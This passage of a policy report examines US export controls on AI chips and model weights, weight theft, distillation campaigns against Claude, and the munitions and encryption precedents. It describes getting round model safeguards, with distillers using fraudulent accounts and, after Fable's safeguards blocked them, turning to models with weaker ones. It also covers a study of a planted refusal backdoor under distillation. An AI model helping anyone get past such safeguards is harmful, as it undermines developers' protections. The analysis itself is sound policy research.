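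The EAR already cover some services that people provide, though narrowly. Under section 744.6, US citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to support military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries, even when the items involved are outside the EAR. An American engineer who took a contract to fine-tune K3 for a Chinese signals intelligence unit would need a licence, even though both could download the model freely. Publishing the weights does not affect this control, because it depends on military use. It binds only US persons, though, so the Chinese army can still have its own engineers do the work.

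### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The most ambitious use of these chokepoints so far is the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It targets companies that rent advanced chips abroad and are headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS says computing power on this scale can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. According to its announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an export regulation.

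The licence requirement applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer newer, faster chips.

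The table compares this with the hardware that some tasks need, assuming each H100 sustains half its peak speed, or 5 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Task | H100 chips needed | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of a trillion-weight model | 16 | 2 per cent |
| Train with 10^24 operations in 90 days | about 260 | about a third |
| Train with 10^25 operations in 90 days | about 2,600 | 3.4 times |
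| Train with 10^26 operations in 90 days | about 25,700 | 34 times |

The threshold is far too low for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on one rented cluster, but high enough for it to run a published model or adapt one with further training. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is true of centres that rent mainly to Chinese firms, as many in South-East Asia do. A large centre with only a few small Chinese customers could stay below the threshold, because only the computing power that goes to restricted companies counts towards it.

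BIS anticipated some ways around the figure. Morrison Foerster explains that the total is taken across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system, including over digital connections. Operators also cannot avoid the controls by building US chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply. Training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication, so the test for linked sites should catch a training run split between buildings. Running a model is easier to divide. A company could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers, run copies of the same open model at each and divide its users' requests among them, unless officials treated the arrangement as evasion.

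The rule's second part concerns the places where much of this renting happens. BIS singled out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for their risk of diversion, and it may add countries to the list. Because companies with a US headquarters are exempt, an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules.

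Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Officials cannot switch off chips that are already abroad, often in the hands of a foreign owner, but they can refuse to let that owner buy the next generation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements significant but contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

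Early evidence suggests the rule is having an effect. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), published on 5 December. The firm also says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China anyway. If each chip and its share of servers and cooling draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips, enough for dozens of clusters that could each train a model with 10^26 operations in three months. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may now train at home and run their models overseas.

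### How a chip control differs from a weight control

Smuggling undermines chip controls less than weight controls. Someone who smuggles 1,000 chips into China needs another shipment to deliver more, but one smuggled copy of a weights file can be duplicated for any number of recipients. Chip controls can therefore slow a developer down even when many chips get through, while weight controls have to stop almost every attempt.

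A provider can also withdraw rented computing power. If a customer in Singapore turns out to be working for a Chinese intelligence service, the data centre can end the contract. The service then loses access to the chips the same day, though it keeps any weights it has already downloaded.

Chip controls also apply regardless of which model the customer runs, who made it or whether anyone published it. Officials therefore do not have to decide whether K3 is more dangerous than GLM 5.3, or choose a technical threshold for models. But a licensing officer cannot use a chip control to stop one dangerous model while leaving the rest alone. An essay in Just Security on American technological power similarly argues that controls "may buy time" but cannot determine who leads in AI while open-weight releases spread innovation around the world. Judging by the lag figures for open models, a licence for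 closed weights could also do no more than buy time.

The rule depends on exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS fill that gap. For now, the same customer may face stricter rules in Kuala Lumpur than in the United States, although American providers have other reasons to be careful about such customers.

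BIS justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence use, but the licence requirement depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters, as it did under ECCN 4E091. Officials can consider a civilian purpose only when they review an application, case by case. The one exemption based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, and which BIS does not consider the same kind of threat. Data centre operators that rely on this exemption will have to find out what their customers are running, and customers can switch the same chips from ranking products to fine-tuning an open model within a day.

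## Theft and distillation of closed models

Theft and distillation both move a closed model's capabilities abroad without a licence application that officials could refuse. A spy can copy the developer's weights. A rival can also query the model under a false name and train its own model on the replies, which gives it an imitation of the original's capabilities but not the weights themselves.

### The size of a weights file

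A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over six hours, or about three if the weights are quantized to half a byte each. The file fits on one hard drive, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

Model weights are harder for governments to track than missiles or centrifuges, because inspectors cannot count copies of a file. An intercontinental missile weighs tens of tonnes, and satellites can photograph its silo. A state needs several thousand early-model centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, along with special metals that few firms sell and a large hall with a steady power supply. Inspectors can count and seal the centrifuges.

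A thief also needs hardware to run the model, in this case 35 H100 chips in five ordinary servers. That requirement would stop most amateurs, but few well-funded companies and no states.

### Theft and the cost of security

The standard reference on this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to take weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one. It also defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a developer at each level should be able to withstand.

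| Level | Attacker the developer should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state cyber services |

Criminals who steal a model's weights may demand a ransom or sell them. A rival company would save the cost of training, and an intelligence service would gain a model it could use without a supplier seeing its queries.

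Much of the burden of protecting weights falls on research. A developer has to give fewer employees access to the weights, isolate the machines that hold them and inspect outgoing data, all of which slows down staff who work with the weights every day. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a proposed data centre standard, therefore calls for rules that preserve productivity. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, proposes a national sprint to reach SL5, which implies that developers have not reached it yet.

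Developers say little about how they rate on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a security standard meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. The standard therefore fell short of SL4. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said such information is "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate. As a result, foreign governments and customers have no reliable way to compare developers.

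Public evidence of theft is thin, although victims may not detect or disclose it. The best recent case involves Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts models for other businesses. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company disclosed on 10 November 2026 that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Its first notice, in October, had reported no sign of access to customers' models. The intruders were probably criminals reselling access to AI models, and the weights did not come from a frontier laboratory.

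Lawful recipients can also leak model weights. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models. A licence would not necessarily have prevented this, since the customer was entitled to have the file.

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the know-how used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that training methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can be shared in a brief conversation. A competitor who learns a better training method still needs its own training run, but it may need a much smaller one.

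### Why replies carry capability

A developer can collect many of a strong model's step-by-step solutions and train a weaker model to predict their text, adjusting its weights when the prediction is wrong. The weaker model learns to take similar steps on new problems. It has its own weights, perhaps in a different architecture, and its developer never sees the strong model's weights.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The small model gained much more from the stronger models' worked reasoning than from answers alone, but only on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, it scored less than 1 per cent before this training, 3.4 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on worked reasoning.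 On the harder MATH test, it scored 11 per cent with answers alone and 12 to 16 per cent with worked reasoning.

This is why US developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning. But a rival can still use a closed model in other ways. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to write new training exercises, remove errors from existing data and grade a weaker model's attempts.

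Grading matters because the largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and receives a reward for solving them. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra writes that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for this stage. A rival can use a closed model to grade the attempts, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the attempts themselves must come from the model in training, which takes a lot of computing power.

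Some properties of the original model pass on less easily. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained a model on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, then trained other models on its outputs. All the other models improved on GPQA, even when they had seen only number sequences written by the first model. The researchers also planted a hidden habit of refusing requests that contained a trigger, but it barely passed through text. This fits Anthropic's claim that its safeguards do not survive distillation, though a planted habit is not the same as a safeguard.

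### The accusations and the replies

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger figures in September.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
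|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |

These counts are Anthropic's own, and they measure traffic, not training data. Anthropic says some of the traffic came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose requests the two companies secretly forwarded to Claude, and that Moonshot saved at least some of the replies for training. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted surveillance footage of a single person for analysis. Such a user could therefore receive help from a US model without knowing it, and a licence requirement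 based on the customer's nationality would have worked only if Anthropic had identified the customer behind the intermediary.

Other developers have made similar complaints. Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning to train its R1 model, released in early 2025. CNAS cites a Google report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts. Google did not name the company responsible.

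US officials adopted the accusation in 2026. A White House memorandum of 23 April described "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities mainly in China. In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models on a large scale. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

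Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the public record. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models were released later. They also write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced in July. Fable 5 had been available for only three days in June and again from 1 July, and the only attempt to distil it described in Anthropic's September report was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have evidence that they did not publish, but the advisory is a poor basis for deciding which models were trained on the outputs of which others.

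China's Commerce Ministry responded on the companies' behalf, calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the US campaign as a way to align Congress and the executive branch behind one agenda.

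The ministry is right that distillation is common. The Zyphra practitioner says the company also distils from other models, because it costs far less than paying people to write examples. But the ministry's published reply does not address the false identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes, which distinguish the alleged campaigns from ordinary use.

The US government has been quicker to accuse Chinese firms than to punish them. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

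### How much distillation helps

Lambert estimated that the exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. His institute's Olmo 3 model used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of its training. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share was negligible and distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later training stages. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so his conclusion may not hold for the later campaigns. Token counts are a crude measure of the benefit, though, because training on a stronger model's replies sometimes makes the weaker model worse.

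Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes, from limited evidence, that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. The saving can be much larger on a single benchmark.

A distilled model's size limits how much it can learn. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses 37 billion weights at a time, scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA. A 32-billion-weight model distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-weight one scored 33.8 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Small distilled models also tend to store fewer facts.

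CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they used distillation without benefiting from it. Their use of distillation is good evidence that they expect a benefit, but not of how large it is. CNAS concedes that measuring the benefit would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

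Sources disagree about how distillation affects chip controls. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reported that distillation is spreading and could undercut the controls. Anthropic argues that companies need advanced chips to distil at scale, so the controls also limit distillation. Both points have some force. Distillation saves Chinese companies scarce computing power because the US developer's servers generate the training data, but the companies still need their own chips to train on it. Lambert thinks restricted access to chips is one reason Chinese laboratories have become good at distillation.

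### The October 2026 countermeasures

On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had reduced distillers' harvest of data by 90 to 99 per cent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the figure refers to the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract. Anthropic now restricts what customers can change in a conversation that contains a record of this reasoning. According to Anthropic's support pages, the rule covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 but only new accounts on several other models.

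According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, but a legitimate customer can still be charged for a blocked request.

A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion tokens based on Lambert's estimate for February, and 15 to 38 billion based on the estimate for Alibaba. Epoch AI notes that researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion. Today's models may need more data, and the remaining replies may be less useful, but a determined company could probably still get something worthwhile. Anthropic also cannot count extraction that it fails to detect.

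Distillers can also adapt to defences or switch to a less protected model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) compares distillation defences with earlier AI security defences that worked against fixed attackers but failed once the attackers adapted. According to Anthropic, when Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy its hacking skills, the company turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US laboratory's best model because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

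Developers therefore need to cooperate, and the US agencies recommend that they share information with each other and with cloud companies. Privacy promises limit this sharing. Amazon, for example, guarantees its cloud customers that it will not pass their prompts or replies to the developer of the model they use. The agencies also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, which could give a wrongly suspected customer worse answers without warning.

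Lambert thinks that fully blocking distillation is almost impossible while developers sell access through APIs, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) is similarly pessimistic. Developers can avoid the problem by not selling general access. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Most developers will not want to give up the revenue from general access for every model.

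### What a licence adds

A licence can still reduce the risk of theft by limiting how many sites store a model's weights. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be about 18 per cent. Officials can also make security a condition of the licence, as BIS did for foreign storage sites in 2025.

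A developer needs no export licence to keep model weights at its main site at home, where a foreign spy would probably look first. Protecting that site takes security rules that apply whether or not the developer exports anything. Preventing distillation takes further rules about who may query a model and how closely the seller must check them. A government that required licences for exporting weights but neglected the other two sets of rules would mainly restrict honest customers, while a hostile state could still steal the weights or buy the model's replies and train an imitation on them.

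Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concludes that Chinese military and public security bodies use models partly distilled from Western ones. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek.

### How much delay, and whether it is worth having

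Supporters of controls can accept all this and reply that a delay is worth having. A government rarely keeps a technology from a capable rival for ever, but a few months can let defenders prepare. The size of the delay depends on which route the control closes:

- **Direct transfer.** A foreign buyer who cannot get closed weights has to wait about half a year for a comparable open model, going by the lag already described.
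- **Distillation.** If ending distillation doubled the compute a company needed, and its compute budget grew 4.6-fold a year like the largest training runs, it would fall about five and a half months behind. A fourfold increase would mean about eleven months. The delay would be shorter if the company's algorithms also improved.
- **Rented chips.** Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would add at least six months to each release.

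These delays overlap, so they cannot be added together. A reasonable estimate is a delay of about half a year from a well-enforced control on weights alone, and perhaps a year if developers also limit distillation and the government limits rented chips. The figures for distillation and rented chips are rough, since the first rests on a weak estimate of distillation's benefit and the second on a company's forecast about itself.

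A successful theft would remove the first delay within an afternoon. But the thief would get only one version of the model, which would be outdated within a year or so without further thefts. Security that forces a spy to start again with each new model therefore has some value even if it sometimes fails.

Half a year is a long time for defenders, given that US officials wanted only a few weeks in June 2026. It is much less useful against an army that needs several years to build a model into its command systems, because the army can start with a weaker model and replace it when a better one arrives.

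## Treating weights as munitions, and the precedent of encryption

A dual-use control on closed weights gains perhaps half a year. The United States also has a stricter system for munitions. If the State Department put frontier weights on the US Munitions List, they would become defense articles, in the same legal category as missile parts. It has not listed any general-purpose model. The closest precedent is encryption software, which the department licensed as a munition until 1996. Like model weights, encryption software was a file that anyone could copy, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the control.

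### How an item becomes a defense article

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate defense articles. In practice, the State Department keeps the list of these articles, with the Defense Department's agreement. It can add an item without asking for public comments because it treats the list as a military and foreign affairs matter. Congress has barred the courts from reviewing these designations. Removing an item takes longer because the President must first give two congressional committees 30 days' notice.

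An item qualifies if it fits a description on the list or performs as well as something that does. Under the munitions regulations, the State Department can also add a new kind of item if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The item stays in Category XXI until officials write a permanent entry. When deciding whether to add an item, officials consider what it can do and how other countries control it, according to eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*. The second factor counts against listing weights for now, because the United States removed its only export control entry for them in November 2026.

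The test for putting an item on the munitions list used to be harder to meet. Under an older version of the rules, archived by the privacy group EPIC as *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, officials asked mainly whether an item was "inherently military in character". A chatbot that helps people write letters would have failed that test. It might meet the current one, judging by how the State Department handled large underwater drones in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Companies told the department that oceanographers and the oil industry use some of these drones. Officials agreed, but kept drones over 3,000 pounds on the list if they can operate for long periods without human interaction, because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon. They did add a licence exemption for some scientific and commercial uses.

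R Street, a US think tank, argues that a general-purpose AI service with hundreds of millions of users is not a defense article. That is right under the current munitions list, but the drone decision suggests that civilian customers would not stop the State Department from adding such a service. The department would have a harder time showing that the service provides a critical advantage when a foreign army can download a comparable open model about half a year later.

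### What a listing would change for a developer

A company that makes a defense article even once must register with the State Department, whether or not it exports anything. A developer that trained a listed model only for its own use would therefore have to register. The dual-use rules do not require registration.

The developer would then need the State Department's approval for foreign employees who work with the weights. JD Supra's legal guide *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* lists ordinary work that can count as an export to a foreign engineer in the same office, including opening a code repository, joining a debugging session or discussing a design on a video call. BIS's 2025 rule exempted most foreign employees of US developers, but the munitions rules have no equally broad exemption. They also count past nationalities, so a Canadian researcher who grew up in Shanghai as a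 Chinese citizen would be treated as both Chinese and Canadian.

The State Department has a policy of refusing licences for China. The same policy covers Belarus, Burma, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, according to FindLaw. Russia is on a second list with narrow exceptions. If weights were treated as munitions, a US laboratory with many Chinese-born researchers who don't yet have permanent residence might have to move them off its main project.

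Listing weights as munitions would also remove them from the EAR, so no dual-use licence exception would apply to them. A German firm that built listed weights into a translation device would need US approval to sell the device in Austria, however small the weights' share of its value. The State Department has its own exemptions, but they cover fewer allies than the 18 partners in the 2025 rule. Canada has a long-standing one, and approved companies in Britain and Australia have had one since 2024. Japan, France and Germany have nothing comparable.

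Treating weights as munitions might also affect foreign customers of hosted models. The munitions rules cover "defense services", which include helping a foreign person use a defense article. A developer that runs a listed model for a customer abroad could be supplying such a service even if no weights leave the country. The State Department would therefore have a better legal argument than the Commerce Department had against Anthropic in June 2026, when Commerce had to claim that access was an export.

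For wilful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for dual-use items. The ban on judicial review is only partly distinctive, because Congress also exempts most dual-use decisions from ordinary review, and Cremean (2025) argues that courts defer to those decisions. Weights would be harder to monitor than ordinary arms. R Street notes that inspectors check serial numbers and visit storage sites, and a hosted model has neither. Inspectors could visit a foreign server that held listed weights but couldn't tell whether someone had made another copy.

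### Models that may already qualify

Some specialised models may already be defense articles. The Munitions List covers fire-control and guidance systems, and many entries extend to software and technical data directly related to the listed weapons. A model that a contractor trained to steer a particular missile or choose targets for an armed drone would probably fall under one of these entries. A separate category covers classified articles, so a model trained on classified data would be controlled whatever its purpose.

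Training data can also bring other models under munitions controls. A JD Supra article warns about datasets that reflect the performance of listed weapons. If an engineer fine-tuned an open model on the radar measurements of a US fighter aircraft, the new model might reproduce those measurements on request, so sending its weights abroad may amount to sending the data. The original open model would be unaffected.

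The case for including general-purpose models rests on tests described in a Just Security essay. The Law Reform Institute and a specialist who had analysed export questions for the State Department asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of listed weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data. If a foreign customer receives such an answer, the developer may have exported it. Someone who holds the weights can extract more such answers, with no supplier filtering them.

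The claim that the weights themselves are therefore technical data is much harder to support. The specialist's view was not an official ruling, and the munitions rules exclude information already in the public domain, which is where developers get much of their training text. The argument would also apply to Chinese open models that Americans have already downloaded, since those models could presumably give similar answers. If officials accepted it, a student who took a laptop containing one of those models to a conference abroad could be treated as an arms exporter.

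A developer can ask the State Department for a ruling without registering first. Officials consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and give a preliminary response within ten working days. If they have not given a final answer after 45 days, the developer may ask them to speed up.

### The proposals

Most people who compare frontier models with weapons have not asked the government to list the models as weapons. *Defense in Depth* (2024), which the US company Gladstone AI wrote under a State Department contract, compared the dangers of advanced AI with the introduction of nuclear weapons, but its main proposals were domestic. It proposed that Congress create an agency to license the training of models above a computing threshold, and urgently consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. The State Department published none of this as its own policy, and Congress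 did not create the agency.

The ENFORCE Act, which Rep. Michael McCaul and members of both parties introduced in May 2024, took the dual-use route. The sponsors wanted to remove doubts about whether BIS could control AI systems under the Export Control Reform Act. The bill covered models highly capable of dangerous tasks, such as helping people make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks, and would have let BIS require licenses for Americans' work with foreigners on such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a large majority that month, but the full House never voted on it and it lapsed in January 2025. Later that month, BIS used its existing powers to publish a control on closed weights.

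*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rival states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It also proposes that governments track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, and protect weights from theft. It warns against releasing the weights of models that could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. The fissile comparison fits chips, which a factory makes and an inspector can count, but it offers little guidance on how to license weights, and the paper does not call for listing them as munitions.

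The proposals of 2026 also stay within dual-use law or outside export law altogether:

| Proposal | What it would control | Legal status sought | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI action plan (2024) | Training above a compute limit; publication of powerful weights | Domestic licensing; arms comparison only | Not adopted |
| ENFORCE Act (2024) | Models with dangerous skills; Americans' work on them with foreigners | Dual-use | Lapsed in January 2025 |
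| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Chips, and weights at risk of theft or release | Fissile material comparison only | No government has adopted it as doctrine |
| Remote Access Security Act (2026 House text) | Foreign use of controlled items over a network | Dual-use | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| Mayer Brown's temporary list entry (2026) | Models that meet published technical criteria | Dual-use | BIS has not used it for frontier models |
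| House "kill switch" bill (2026) | Risky models, at home or abroad | Domestic shutdown power | Not enacted |

None of these proposals would classify weights as munitions. One likely reason is that the people who want controls mostly want US developers to stay ahead, and a munitions listing would make those developers lose foreign staff and customers. The State Department could still list weights as munitions without a new law.

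### How encryption left the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. US intelligence agencies wanted foreigners to use keys short enough to break. From 1992 the State Department quickly approved exports of software with 40-bit keys, and companies such as Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, sold a version with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad.

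US export controls on encryption did little to stop determined users from getting Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the program free in 1991 with long encryption keys, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence, but prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could post abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program without anyone exporting a file.

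The engineer Phil Karn raised the same inconsistency with the State Department. Officials told him that a cryptography textbook could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk containing the code printed in the book was a munition. Karn sued and lost in 1996. The judge rejected his free speech claim and held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation. The same provision would protect a listing of model weights from court review today.

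Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had more success. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused him permission to share both an encryption program called Snuffle and the paper describing it. A district court ruled that both were speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed about source code by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work, according to Rozenshtein.

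Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Commerce officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said the electronic version would need a licence. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the government's new rules, so neither appeals court left a binding decision that the export controls were unconstitutional.

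President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list at the end of 1996, but it remained restricted. His order treated encryption software as controlled because of what it does, regardless of any information it conveys, and Commerce did not apply its usual exclusion for published software. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that would give the authorities access to keys. In January 2000 Commerce dropped most of these restrictions. Companies could then sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online after notifying the government by email.

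### Why the control gave way

The US government was restricting encryption software that foreigners could write themselves. Cryptographers published their methods in journals, and a competent programmer anywhere could turn them into working software. US companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and adversaries could still get strong encryption. These losses grew with online shopping, because banks and retailers needed the same strong encryption everywhere.

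The key lengths permitted for export also became too short to be secure. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Foreign customers who bought the approved American products were therefore exposed to moderately equipped criminals as well as to US intelligence.

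Accounts differ on how much credit the courts deserve for the relaxation of encryption controls. EFF, which represented Bernstein, says its litigation helped establish the principle that "code is speech". Rozenshtein points out that the withdrawn Bernstein opinion has no legal force, although other judges have often cited it. The government announced the relaxation in September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled in Bernstein and before the Sixth Circuit ruled in Junger, so the Junger decision cannot have caused it. The lawsuits made the control harder to keep, but commercial pressure had forced concessions before either appeals court ruled.

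The control kept most people abroad on weak encryption for years because they used whatever came with their browser, even though anyone who cared enough could get PGP. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which attackers could use to break into supposedly secure connections.

### Where the comparison with weights holds

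Frontier model weights cost far more to produce than the encryption programs that Zimmermann and Bernstein each wrote largely alone. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. Foreign programmers could replace American encryption by working from published papers, but replacing a closed frontier model also requires a large supply of chips. Export controls on weights would therefore restrict something scarce, which the controls on encryption did not.

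Model weights are almost as easy to copy as encryption software. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and a frontier model fits on a hard drive. The printed book is the only route used to export PGP that would not work for weights. At two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, a model with a trillion weights would fill 400 million pages, which is too many to scan back in. But someone who wants to publish weights can use a website instead.

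AI developers can also earn money abroad without exporting the weights, by selling access to models hosted at home. Browser companies had to put encryption on the customer's own computer, so restricting exports of the software also restricted its sale. This difference is probably why US companies objected less to the 2025 rule's controls on weights than to its controls on chips. A munitions listing that also covered hosted access would remove this advantage and recreate the commercial pressure against controls seen in the 1990s.

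Delaying access also matters more for model weights than it did for encryption. A sound encryption program from 1991 could protect messages for decades, so a single leak permanently defeated the policy. A stolen model falls behind newer ones within a year or so, and a control that fails for one model can still work for the next.

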